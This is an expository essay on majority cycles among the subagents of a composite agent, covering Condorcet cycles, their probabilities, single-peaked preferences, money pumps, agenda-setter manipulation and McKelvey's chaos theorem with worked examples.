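# Majority cycles among subagents and structure-induced equilibrium

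## Subagents, majority votes and Condorcet cycles

A majority cycle is a sequence of alternatives in which each one loses a majority vote to the next, and the last loses to the first. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that such cycles can arise even when every voter is consistent, and they have since become a subject of social choice theory, the study of how many preferences combine into one decision. The voters can also be parts of a single agent, such as a person's competing drives or an AI system's competing tendencies, and then the agent as a whole can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Political scientists found the same problem in legislatures, and one of their answers is the structure-induced equilibrium, which is an outcome that some majority would vote against but that survives because no one both entitled and willing to propose a change can get it passed.

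A subagent is part of a larger agent and has its own consistent preferences. Consistent preferences let the subagent compare any two alternatives and are transitive, meaning that if it prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z. With finitely many alternatives, a utility function can always represent such preferences by giving each alternative a number, with higher numbers for preferred alternatives, but no utility function can represent preferences that run in a circle. A composite agent is an agent whose choices result from applying a procedure to its subagents' preferences.

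Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat one agent as several because people hold conflicting drives and still act as one agent, and large neural networks seem to encode competing tendencies too. In their model, each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The composite agent's utility is a weighted sum of the subagents' utilities. Every subagent can gain by joining the composite only if there are at least three possible outcomes. John Wentworth came to subagents from economics. According to *Why Not Subagents?*, he first asked what utility function the world's financial markets have, and concluded that they have none. A market of utility-maximising traders leaves no sure profit for an outsider to extract, but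 the market as a whole does not maximise anything.

Lee and colleagues add the subagents' utilities, which requires a common scale, and Wentworth's committee requires unanimous consent, which gives every member a veto. Majority voting needs neither a common scale nor unanimous consent, so it is a natural procedure to try. The majority relation places x above y when more than half of the subagents prefer x to y. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that this relation places above every other, and there can be at most one.

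### Three subagents and three votes

The smallest example has three subagents and three alternatives. Subagent 1 ranks them A, B, C; subagent 2 ranks them B, C, A; subagent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each gives utility 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Subagent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Subagent 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A beats B by two votes to one, because subagents 1 and 3 prefer A. B beats C by the same margin, because subagents 1 and 2 prefer B. Transitivity would then require A to beat C, but subagents 2 and 3 prefer C, so C wins that vote two to one. There is no Condorcet winner, and no utility function can represent the composite's preferences, since it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

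Under pure majority rule, where anyone may propose any alternative at any time, this composite never settles. Whatever the status quo (the alternative that stays in force if no proposal passes), two subagents want to replace it. An outsider who charges for each replacement can therefore run a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it started but with less money.

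The cycle arises partly because different majorities win the votes. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A to B, while subagents 1 and 2 prefer B to C. Only subagent 1 belongs to both majorities, so it is the only one that must prefer A to C by transitivity. If the same two subagents had won both votes, each would have to prefer A to C, and together they would win that vote too. Any two majorities share at least one member, but the shared members may not form a majority.

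Majority voting also ignores how much each subagent cares. Raising subagent 1's utility for A from 2 to 200 would not change any vote. When the composite switches from A to C, subagents 2 and 3 gain one unit of utility each, and subagent 1 loses two. The other two votes follow the same pattern, so each subagent wins the two votes that matter less to it and loses the one that matters most. After a full cycle, all three have the utility they started with.

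A majority cycle can occur without the example's perfect symmetry or narrow margins. In *Order, order!*, Leventhall describes a committee of ten in which three members rank the proposals A, C, B, four rank them C, B, A, and three rank them B, A, C. B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four.

A cleverer way of combining rankings would not entirely remove the difficulty. Suppose a procedure must turn every possible combination of subagents' rankings of three or more alternatives into one transitive ranking, with ties allowed. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no such procedure can respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of alternatives using only the subagents' preferences over that pair, and also avoid a dictator, meaning a single subagent whose strict preferences always prevail.

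Majority voting respects unanimity and compares each pair of options separately, but it does not guarantee a transitive ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) shows this with the same three rankings as above. Arrow let procedures use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. That reason may carry less weight inside a machine. The subagents of Lee and colleagues, for example, are built to measure utility in a common unit. Where no such unit exists, Arrow's restriction applies to subagents as it does to citizens.

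### How often cycles arise

An example proves that cycles are possible but doesn't show how common they are. The usual first estimate assumes that each subagent draws its ranking independently and at random, with every ranking equally likely. Social choice theorists call this the impartial culture.

With three subagents and three alternatives, each subagent has six possible rankings, which makes 6³ = 216 combinations. A cycle in the direction of the example needs the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one for each subagent, and there are six ways to assign them. The opposite cycle needs ACB, CBA and BAC, which can also be assigned in six ways. So 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6%.

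With very many subagents the figure for three alternatives rises to about 8.8%, and it helps to see why it stops there. Consider three margins of victory: A over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle occurs when all three are positive or all three are negative. If the margins were independent, like three coin tosses, that would happen a quarter of the time. But a transitive subagent can never vote in favour on all three comparisons, or against on all three, and this gives any two of its votes a correlation of −1/3. As the number of subagents grows, the margins approach a normal distribution with that same correlation, and the probability of a cycle approaches

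1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

The consistency of the individual subagents thus removes nearly two thirds of the cycles that coin tossing would produce.

More alternatives make matters worse. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the probabilities that a Condorcet winner exists. Subtracting them from one gives the chance that there is none:

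| Alternatives | Three subagents | Very many subagents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |

With ten alternatives and very many subagents, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 48.9%. Figures like this understate how often cycles occur, because with four or more alternatives, a Condorcet winner can exist even when the others form a cycle.

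For a composite agent, the more informative case may be a few subagents choosing among many possible actions. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, showed that with a fixed number 2k − 1 of subagents and n alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls toward zero in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k) as n grows. For three subagents the probability is approximately 2.78/√n, a result Robert May had proved earlier, so with a thousand alternatives there is roughly a 9% chance that one of them beats all the others.

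A rough argument shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each of the three subagents gives every alternative a random score between 0 and 1, with lower scores being better. If an alternative has small scores x, y and z, the probability that a random rival scores lower with at least two subagents, and so beats it, is about xy + xz + yz. To beat all of about n rivals, the alternative needs this sum to be around 1/n or less, so its scores must typically be around 1/√n. The probability of three scores that low is of order n^(−3/2). Since there are n alternatives, the probability that one of them beats all the others is of order 1/√n.

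These numbers depend on the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, known as the impartial culture. Under it, subagents have no tendency to agree that one alternative is better than another, and they are no more likely to rank similar alternatives close together than dissimilar ones. Sauermann gives the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. Someone who likes beaches will rank most of the beach houses high, and some houses are simply nicer than others. Both facts make a Condorcet winner more likely. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls the impartial culture highly unrealistic and cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters prefer alternatives closer to them in a space of positions, a standard model in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with fifty. With fully random rankings,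 15 voters have a Condorcet winner only 65% of the time with just seven alternatives.

Some distributions, though, make cycles more likely than fully random rankings do. Suppose each of three subagents draws its ranking only from the three in the example, ABC, BCA and CAB, with equal chances. Their majority vote cycles whenever all three draws differ, which happens with probability 6/27 = 2/9, four times the probability for fully random rankings. Sauermann proved that no other distribution makes a cycle more likely, and that the same holds for any number of alternatives if the subagents draw from the full set of rotated rankings. With three alternatives and many subagents drawing from this rotated set, a cycle becomes nearly certain. Tsetlin and colleagues (2003) showed earlier, for three alternatives and very large samples, that random rankings maximise the probability of cycles, provided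 the underlying population has no majority intransitivity.

That proviso matters here because subagents' rankings aren't drawn from a uniform distribution. Subagents that training has shaped towards one shared objective should agree far more than random rankings do, and subagents with rotating priorities could agree far less. The 1/18 and 8.8% figures can serve as reference points, but we can't treat them as forecasts without knowing which kind of subagents an agent has.

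### Alternatives on a line

Strict majority cycles cannot occur when the alternatives lie along a single line, such as a scale from cautious to bold or from cheap to expensive, and every subagent's preferences are single-peaked. A subagent's preferences are single-peaked if it has one best point on the line, called its ideal point, and likes alternatives less and less as they move away from that point in either direction. The subagents must agree on the order of the alternatives along the line, but their ideal points can be anywhere on it.

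The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of subagents and single-peaked preferences, the majority relation is a transitive ranking with the median subagent's ideal point at the top. Suppose three subagents have ideal points at 2, 5 and 9, and each prefers whatever lies closer to its own point. The median is 5. The subagents at 5 and 9 vote against moving down to 4, and those at 2 and 5 vote against moving up to 6. Any other move away from 5 also fails, because the median subagent and everyone on the opposite side from the move oppose it, and together they form a majority. Moving the third ideal point from 9 to 900 leaves the outcome at 5, so the median outcome, like any other majority decision, doesn't reflect how strong the subagents' preferences are.

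The absence of cycles also has a short proof. If three alternatives lie on a line, no subagent ranks the middle one last, because at least one of the outer two lies beyond it from the subagent's ideal point. Call the middle alternative M, and suppose there were a cycle in which M beats P, P beats Q and Q beats M. The majority that prefers P to Q and the majority that prefers Q to M must share a member, and that member ranks M last, which single-peaked preferences rule out. When every vote has a strict winner, any longer cycle contains one of length three, so the same argument rules out longer cycles.

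A cycle is possible in the three-subagent example because, as Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, no ordering of the alternatives makes all three rankings single-peaked. The middle alternative in such an ordering could not be anyone's last choice, but subagent 1 puts C last, subagent 2 puts A last and subagent 3 puts B last. Changing subagent 3's ranking from C, A, B to C, B, A removes the cycle. All three rankings are then single-peaked along the line A, B, C, subagent 2 is the median, and its favourite, B, beats both A and C.

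With an even number of subagents, votes can tie. Suppose one of two subagents ranks the alternatives C, A, B and the other ranks them B, C, A. They tie on A against B and on B against C, but both prefer C to A. The group has no strict cycle, but its majority preferences are still not transitive. The economist Hervé Moulin's solution is to add a phantom voter, a fixed extra ranking that is single-peaked along the same line. This makes the number of voters odd again and restores Black's result.

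These results depend on the options lying on a single line. A composite agent that has to settle two issues at once, such as how much to spend and how much risk to take, chooses a point in a plane. In general, no subagent is the median in every direction of that plane, so majority cycles are no longer ruled out.

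## How an outsider or agenda setter exploits a cycle

An outsider can run a money pump on a composite that has a majority cycle. An agenda setter, who decides which proposals the subagents vote on and in what order, can move the votes along the cycle and stop at the alternative she likes best.

### Three trades and three fees

Suppose the composite in the three-subagent example holds A. An outsider offers to replace A with C, then C with B, and then B with A. Each trade that passes carries a fee of 0.1 units of utility for every subagent, including the one that voted against it. The subagents treat each offer as if it were the last. The table gives each subagent's gain or loss after the fee.

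| Trade | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | −2.1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 2 and 3 |
| C to B | +0.9 | +0.9 | −2.1 | 1 and 2 |
| B to A | +0.9 | −2.1 | +0.9 | 1 and 3 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | |

Two subagents approve each trade, and after three trades the composite is back at A with every subagent 0.3 poorer. The outsider has collected 0.9 and can start again. He could charge far more, because each member of a winning majority gains one unit from the switch and would accept any fee below 1. At 0.99 per trade, one trip around the cycle costs every subagent 2.97, which is more than the 2 units it gets from its favourite alternative.

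Philosophers use the same scheme to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational in a single person. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a dean who offers a new professor three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor would accept $500 less for the prestige of the next rank up, but not $1,000 less to go up two ranks, so these preferences form a cycle. The dean charges $20 for each swap, and after three swaps the professor holds the original contract and has lost $60.

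It is less clear whether a group's cycle is irrational in the same sense. In *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, Edward holds that it does not seem to be, because each member is consistent and the voting rule is fair. Either way, the composite has a reason to avoid the money pump, since all three subagents end up worse off by their own standards.

### An agenda that leaves everyone worse off

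An agenda setter can do damage without charging a fee. Suppose three subagents rank four alternatives as follows, and x is the status quo.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Subagent 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Subagent 3 | b | a | x | y |

The setter first proposes a, and subagents 2 and 3 vote to replace x with it. She then proposes b, which subagents 1 and 3 prefer to a. Finally she proposes y, which subagents 1 and 2 prefer to b, and closes the voting. Each subagent has won two of the three votes, but all three prefer x to y, which is one place lower in each of their rankings.

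The setter needs the power to end the voting as well as to propose alternatives. If anyone could call one more vote, between y and x, all three subagents would vote to restore x.

An agenda setter can sometimes exploit a cycle just by controlling the order of voting. Suppose the subagents with the cycle over A, B and C vote first between two of these, then between the winner and the third. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. The alternative that enters last always wins, so the setter can get any of the three by choosing the order.

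### Subagents that look ahead

All these schemes rely on short-sighted votes. Under foresighted voting, a subagent compares the final outcomes that the two options would lead to, rather than the options themselves. It finds these outcomes by backward induction, working out the last vote first, then the vote before it, and so on back to the present one.

Foresight changes the result of the last example, but the setter can still make any of the three alternatives win. Suppose A meets B and the winner faces C. The subagents know that C would beat A and lose to B, so their first vote decides between C and B. Subagents 1 and 2 prefer B, so B wins. Subagent 1 votes against its favourite, A, because A would then lose to C. By the same reasoning, C wins if A enters last, and A wins if B enters last. To get the alternative she wants, the setter only has to pick a different order from the one that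 works on short-sighted subagents.

Foresight works better against the money pump. Suppose the subagents know all three offers in advance and a refusal ends the trading. If they held B at the third offer, subagents 1 and 3 would vote to return to A, so accepting B at the second offer means ending at A with three fees paid. Subagents 2 and 3 would rather keep C with one fee paid, so the composite would refuse B. The first offer is therefore a choice between C with one fee paid and A with none. Subagents 2 and 3 prefer C, so the composite accepts it, refuses B at the second offer, and pays one fee in total.

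Even after that fee, subagents 2 and 3 are each 0.9 better off than at the start, although subagent 1 has lost 2.1. Gustafsson accepts that foresight blocks the standard pump in this way, but he describes other pumps that it doesn't block.

In one of them, the outsider repeats any offer the composite refuses, up to three offers in total. The composite can no longer stay at C by refusing B, because the outsider will offer B again and subagents 1 and 2 will accept it as the last offer. At the second offer, the choice is therefore between A with three fees paid and B with two, and subagents 1 and 3 prefer A. If the composite refused C at the first offer, two offers would remain, and it would use them to go to C and then to B, again with two fees paid. So the first vote is also between A with three fees and B with two. Subagents 1 and 3 vote yes every time, and all three subagents end up 0.3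 poorer, just as they did without foresight.

This argument requires the subagents to predict sensible votes even after a vote that sensible subagents would not have cast. Gustafsson finds that assumption questionable, and his "Upfront Money Pump" does without it. An accepted offer now ends the dealing. For the composite, it could go like this:

1. The outsider asks each subagent for 0.1 and promises to make no further offers, so the composite keeps A.
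2. If the composite refuses, he offers to replace A with B for free.
3. If it refuses again, he offers to replace A with C for free.

Subagents 2 and 3 would accept C at the third offer, so rejecting B at the second offer leads to C. Subagents 1 and 2 would therefore accept B. At the first offer, the composite can pay a fee to keep A or end up with B. Subagent 1 gets 1.9 from A after the fee and 1 from B, while subagent 3 gets 0.9 and 0, so both vote to pay. The composite pays to keep what it already had, although all three subagents would be better off if it turned down every offer.

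Here the outsider sells the composite protection against its own later votes. Gustafsson lengthens the sequence until the agent pays more than $1,000,000, provided the agent's preferences don't change with its wealth.

### A setter who adapts her proposals

How far foresight protects subagents from an agenda setter depends on whether she must announce her proposals beforehand. Suppose the same three subagents again choose among x, a, b and y, with x as the status quo. The setter has no vote, and she ranks the alternatives y, b, a, x.

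Suppose the setter must announce a fixed list. The list a, b, y worked on short-sighted subagents, but foresighted ones accept a and stop there, because they know that accepting b would lead to y, and subagents 2 and 3 prefer a to y. The setter does better with the list b, a. Subagents 1 and 3 then vote for b in the first vote, because otherwise a would replace x in the second, and both prefer b to a.

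The setter cannot get y with any fixed agenda. The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that, when voters are foresighted, a setter with a fixed agenda cannot reach any alternative that the status quo covers. The status quo covers an alternative if it beats that alternative and everything that beats the status quo also beats that alternative. Here x covers y, because x beats y and the only alternative that beats x, a, also beats y.

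Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, let the setter choose each proposal after she has seen the previous vote. She can't commit in advance to later proposals, and voting ends after a known number of rounds. They illustrate the model with these same rankings, labelled with different letters. With three rounds, the setter gets y, her favourite, although every subagent prefers the status quo to y.

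The next table shows why. Each entry is the final outcome, given the alternative in force and the number of rounds left.

| In force | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | b | y |
| a | b | y | y |
| b | y | y | y |
| y | y | y | y |

In the last round, the setter proposes whatever she likes best among the alternatives that would pass. Only a would pass against x, only b would pass against a, and she can pass y against b. In the first of three rounds, x is in force and she proposes a. If a passes, the remaining two rounds lead to y. If a fails, x stays in force and they lead to b. Subagents 1 and 2 prefer y to b, so they vote for a. The next two votes, on b and on y, also decide between y and b, so the same two subagents pass them both.

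The setter proposes a, b and y, the same proposals that work on short-sighted subagents, but the reason for voting yes is different. Short-sighted subagents approve a because they prefer it to x. Subagent 1 now approves a, the alternative it likes least, because rejecting it would lead to something worse than y.

Subagents 1 and 2 would both like to keep x, and together they have enough votes to reject every proposal. But subagent 2 likes a best of all, so if a were proposed in the last round, it would join subagent 3 in replacing x with a. Under the fixed list a, b, y, the subagents could have kept x by rejecting every proposal, because the last one, y, would have lost to x. A setter who can adapt can threaten to answer each rejection by proposing a again, so subagent 1 can't count on subagent 2 to keep x.

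Ali and colleagues call a choice problem manipulable if, for every alternative other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority strictly prefer. They assume finitely many alternatives, an odd number of voters and no ties in anyone's preferences. They prove that, if the number of rounds is at least the number of alternatives minus one, the setter gets her favourite from every starting point exactly when the problem is manipulable. The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. Each extra round lets her move to another alternative that she and a majority both prefer, and if the problem is manipulable, such moves run out only at her favourite.

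A small change in the setter's tastes can make the condition fail. Suppose she ranks the alternatives y, b, x, a, so she now prefers x to a. Only a can beat x, and she would never propose it in the last round. The subagents know this, so they can safely reject her other proposals, and x stays in force however many rounds there are. She would do better if she could commit to proposing b and then a, because subagents 1 and 3 would accept b to avoid a, just as before. Ali and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a setter who can't commit does worse than one with a fixed agenda.

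With a finite list of alternatives, manipulability depends on the preferences. When alternatives lie on a line, it usually fails, because no majority will vote to move from the median ideal point towards the setter's. In the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions, it almost always holds.

It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments to her proposals. If a subagent has money under the current outcome, she can propose taking some of it and sharing that among herself and all the other subagents, who will then vote in favour. Under majority rule, she needs only three rounds to get her favourite outcome this way. A subagent or module that can propose how to divide a composite's shared budget would have this kind of power.

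The setter's power also depends on a deadline. Ali and colleagues report that her power shrinks sharply in models where she can keep reopening the decision without limit, so she would gain from inventing a deadline where none exists. Their theorem also assumes that one party has the sole right to make proposals and that everyone can work out how all the later votes will go. The theorem might not apply to subagents that can't see that far ahead, but they would be easier to exploit with the simpler agendas.

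### A flying club and the laboratory

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried out an agenda on a real decision, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose the size and composition of its aircraft fleet. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Both men had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

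A decision of that size needs an agenda. Three hundred possible fleets make 44,850 pairs, and even a knockout in which each vote removes one fleet would take 299 votes, so somebody has to choose a shorter series of questions. Levine and Plott's *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) points out that groups often narrow the range first and then choose from what is left by a fixed procedure. The range may be narrowed by a chairman, a committee report or common consent, so someone can influence the outcome before any formal vote.

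Levine and Plott (1975) first reported on the club, along with several series of experiments, in a working paper that became the two articles. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, a person can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know how wide that range was. The club alone is weak evidence because it voted once under one agenda, so we can't tell what it would have chosen under another. Experiments are more informative because researchers can give different agendas to groups with the same preferences.

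Later experiments show that people use agenda-setting power, though not always in the way the voting models assume. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some committees a chair chose the order, and chairs arranged it in their own favour. Members also traded votes, supporting one another's proposals in return for support of their own, and these trades favoured the proposals that came early. Members did little to punish chairs who exploited their position, because chairs returned support more often than other members did.

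Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, studied a designer who could use subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to steer a group towards his own preferences. The designer succeeded, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. A group may therefore not object to a manipulated agenda, even one that works against most of its members. Ali and colleagues cite studies from outside the laboratory which found that the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more campaign money to legislators with procedural authority.

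All these studies concern people, who can bargain, return favours and resent whoever chairs the vote. The subagents in the worked examples can only vote. Whether the human results apply to a composite depends on which of these other things its subagents can do.

### What a pump needs

The outsider must be free to offer the right alternative at each step. In the standard pump, he offers C when the composite holds A, B when it holds C, and A when it holds B. If the composite can't go back from B to A, perhaps because B is irreversible, the trades end at B and the outsider can't charge for them again.

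Gustafsson doesn't think it matters how likely such a series of offers is. To show that cyclic preferences are irrational, he needs only a possible situation in which they force the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. But the likelihood matters a great deal to someone who builds or runs a composite agent, since a composite that never receives such offers pays nothing.

The outsider collects the most when the subagents share a budget, because the majority can then spend the outvoted subagent's money too. If each subagent had its own funds and paid only for the trades it approved, the pump would still work, but each trip around the cycle would cost each subagent 0.2 instead of 0.3. Separate funds would stop the pump only if every trade also required payment from the outvoted subagent, which would in effect give every subagent a veto.

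A composite can partly protect itself by remembering what it has held and never going back to an alternative it has given up, provided its subagents look ahead. In the standard pump, they then see that accepting C leads to B with two fees paid. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer keeping A without a fee, so the composite refuses the first offer and pays nothing. But this rule doesn't protect against the upfront pump, because there the composite pays while it still holds A and never gives anything up.

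To defeat the upfront pump, the composite has to commit itself. Gustafsson discusses self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would not have chosen from the full list at the start. Such an agent refuses to pay for A when it could have had A for free. Gustafsson objects that the agent still faces the later offers. Remembering an earlier plan doesn't change what it prefers when the next offer comes. If it would take C at the third offer and B at the second, refusing at the first leads it to B, which it likes less than A with the fee paid.

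A composite has the same difficulty when a later majority disagrees with an earlier one. Before the dealing starts, all three subagents would rather reject every offer than pay for A, so they could unanimously agree to reject every offer. When the outsider later offers C for free, subagents 2 and 3 each gain a unit by accepting, and under pure majority rule their two votes are enough to break the agreement. The agreement therefore protects the composite only if something prevents a later majority from overturning it.

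## The chaos theorem and its limits

The cycles so far have run through three or four alternatives. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that when the alternatives fill a plane or a higher-dimensional space, a single majority cycle usually runs through all of them, so a series of votes could lead from any outcome to any other. Results of this kind are called chaos theorems, and some political scientists took them to mean that anything can happen under majority rule. Later work found that the votes required are often far-fetched, and most committees in laboratory experiments have settled near the middle.

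### Outcomes as points

The spatial model treats every possible outcome as a point, with one dimension for each issue. For a composite agent, one axis might be how much it spends and the other how much risk it takes. Each subagent has an ideal point and, in the simplest version of the model, prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to that point, so the ideal point determines all its preferences. This strong assumption rules out a subagent that cares far more about risk than about spending, unless all the others care about the two issues in the same proportion.

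The points a subagent prefers to x are those inside the circle that is centered on its ideal point and passes through x. The win set of x, W(x), contains every point that a majority prefers to x. With three subagents, these are the points inside at least two of the three circles.

When the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, W(x) extends from x in one direction only. In a plane it usually has several petals, which point in different directions and belong to different majorities. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, draws a case with five voters in which four majorities each want to move in a different direction. No two majorities want to move in exactly opposite directions, because they share at least one member, who can't want both.

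### When a core exists

Under majority rule, a point is in the core if its win set is empty. Charles Plott showed in 1967 how much symmetry this usually takes. Suppose the number of subagents is odd and no two have the same ideal point. A point is in the core if it is one subagent's ideal point and the other ideal points form pairs, with each pair on a straight line through it, one on either side. The two subagents in a pair want to move in opposite directions, so a proposal can win at most one of their votes. The subagent in the middle votes against any change, so the proposal fails to get a majority.

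For example, five subagents with ideal points (0, 0), (−3, 0), (2, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 4) have a core at (0, 0). Moving the third subagent from (2, 0) to (200, 0) leaves the core in place, because the members of a pair need not be equally far from the middle. If the third subagent instead moves sideways to (2, 0.3), the proposal (−0.01, 0.1) beats (0, 0), because it is slightly closer to the second and third subagents and clearly closer to the fifth. A smaller sideways move would have the same effect, although the winning proposal would have to be closer to (0, 0). None of the other four ideal points can become the new core, because each lies at a corner of the group and a majority would vote to move inwards.

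The symmetry condition is weaker when several subagents share an ideal point. Miller credits James Enelow and Melvin Hinich with showing that a shared ideal point is in the core if every line through it has fewer than half of all ideal points on each side. For instance, if two of five subagents share an ideal point inside the triangle formed by the other three ideal points, the shared point stays in the core when those three points move slightly.

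A subagent with several votes works like several subagents with the same ideal point, so unequal voting weights can also help produce a Condorcet winner. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, found such a case in the Israeli parliament elected in 1992. The Labor Party was large and fairly central, and its ideal point was a Condorcet winner.

Four subagents in a plane are another exception, because some point is always unbeaten. If their ideal points are the corners of a four-sided figure, it is the point where the diagonals cross. Any proposal to leave it gets at most two of the four votes, and a tie keeps the status quo. With six or a larger even number, Miller finds, an unbeaten point again requires an unlikely symmetry. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) proved in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* that even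 with a continuous spread of voters, a point is unbeaten only if the numbers who want to move in opposite directions from it balance exactly.

### What McKelvey and Schofield proved

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority voting over all the points of a space with two or more dimensions, by voters whose utility falls with distance from their ideal points. He proved that if every point loses to some other point, then for any two points x and y, a finite sequence leads from x to y in which each point beats the one before it. Another such sequence leads from y back to x, so any two points belong to a common cycle.

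In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) dropped the assumption that individuals rank points by distance. He required only that each individual's utility be continuous and that no two individuals have the same preferences throughout any small region. Except under extremely restrictive conditions, virtually all points then belong to the same cycle. The result also covers other voting rules under which exactly one camp wins however the individuals divide into two. Weighted voting without ties is such a rule, so giving some subagents more votes than others doesn't in general prevent the cycle.

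Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem concerns a different kind of path from McKelvey's, though the two theorems are often confused. Schofield assumed differentiable preferences, meaning that utility changes smoothly from point to point, and asked when an outcome can move along a continuous path with a majority in favour of every small movement. McKelvey's paths consist of jumps of any length the agenda setter chooses. In 1995, Jeffrey Banks found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

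### A path that leaves everyone worse off

Suppose three subagents have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), and the status quo is (2, 1), near the middle of the triangle they form. An agenda setter proposes three replacements, one after another. The table gives each subagent's distance from the outcome, so lower numbers are better.

| Outcome | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Majority for the change |
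|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 | |
| (2, −0.9) | 2.19 | 2.19 | 3.90 | 1 and 2 |
| (−1.5, 1.5) | 2.12 | 5.70 | 3.81 | 1 and 3 |
| (4.7, 5.5) | 7.23 | 5.54 | 3.68 | 2 and 3 |

All three proposals pass, yet every subagent prefers the first outcome to the last. A fourth vote to return to (2, 1) would pass unanimously and complete a cycle.

If the setter is working for subagent 1, she can instead use the fourth vote to propose its ideal point, (0, 0). This proposal would have lost to (2, 1), because subagents 2 and 3 would have voted against it, but it beats (4.7, 5.5) unanimously. She could get either of the other two ideal points in the same way, because she has led the composite to a point that every subagent considers worse than any of the three ideal points.

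The setter finds each proposal by reflecting the current outcome across the line that joins two subagents' ideal points. The reflection is as far from each ideal point as the current outcome is, so those two subagents are indifferent between them. Moving the proposal slightly towards the line brings it closer to both ideal points, so both subagents vote for it. The reflection of (2, 1) across the line joining the first two ideal points is (2, −1), and a small move back gives (2, −0.9). For the second proposal, she reflects (2, −0.9) across the line joining the first and third ideal points, which gives (−1.6, 1.5), and for the third she uses the line joining the second and third. The method is nearly the same with five voters. The online explainer *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* draws a line through two of the three voters she wants to win over, with the third beyond the line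 and the current policy on the near side. All three prefer a point directly across the line from the current policy and slightly closer to the line.

As in the cycle over A, B and C, the winners of each vote gain less than the loser loses. In the first vote, subagents 1 and 2 each get about 0.04 closer to their ideal points, while subagent 3 ends up 1.9 farther away. In the third vote, the winners gain less than 0.16 each and subagent 1 loses more than 5.

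### Why such paths always exist

A circle called the yolk makes the proof easiest to follow. A median line is a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side. If the number of subagents is odd and each prefers points closer to its ideal point, a point is unbeaten exactly when every median line passes through it. Usually the median lines have no common point, but they tend to pass through a fairly small central region. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses all of them. Its centre, c, marks the middle of the group, and its radius, r, measures how far the group is from having a core. If r is zero, c is a Condorcet winner.

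A point always beats any rival that is more than 2r further from c. To see why, take a point x and a rival y, and draw the line halfway between them, at right angles to the segment that joins them. Every subagent on x's side of this halfway line prefers x. If |x − y| stands for the distance from x to y, the distance from c to the halfway line is

(|y − c|² − |x − c|²) / (2|x − y|).

Since |x − y| is at most |x − c| + |y − c|, the distance from c to the halfway line is at least half of |y − c| − |x − c|. If y is more than 2r farther from c than x is, the halfway line is therefore more than r from c, and the whole yolk lies on x's side of it. One median line runs parallel to the halfway line and must meet the yolk, so it also lies on x's side. A majority of the ideal points lie on that median line or on the side of it away from the halfway line, and those subagents all vote for x.

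The second part of the proof shows that a majority will always vote to move further out. At least three median lines are tangent to the yolk, since otherwise a smaller circle would meet every median line, and three of these tangent lines form a triangle around the yolk. For any x, at least one of the three lines has x on the same side as c and at a distance h of at least r. The setter reflects x across that line, which adds 4rh, or at least 4r², to the square of its distance from c. A majority of the ideal points lie on the line or beyond it, so the proposal passes if the setter moves it slightly back towards the line. By repeating this, the setter can get as far from c as she likes.

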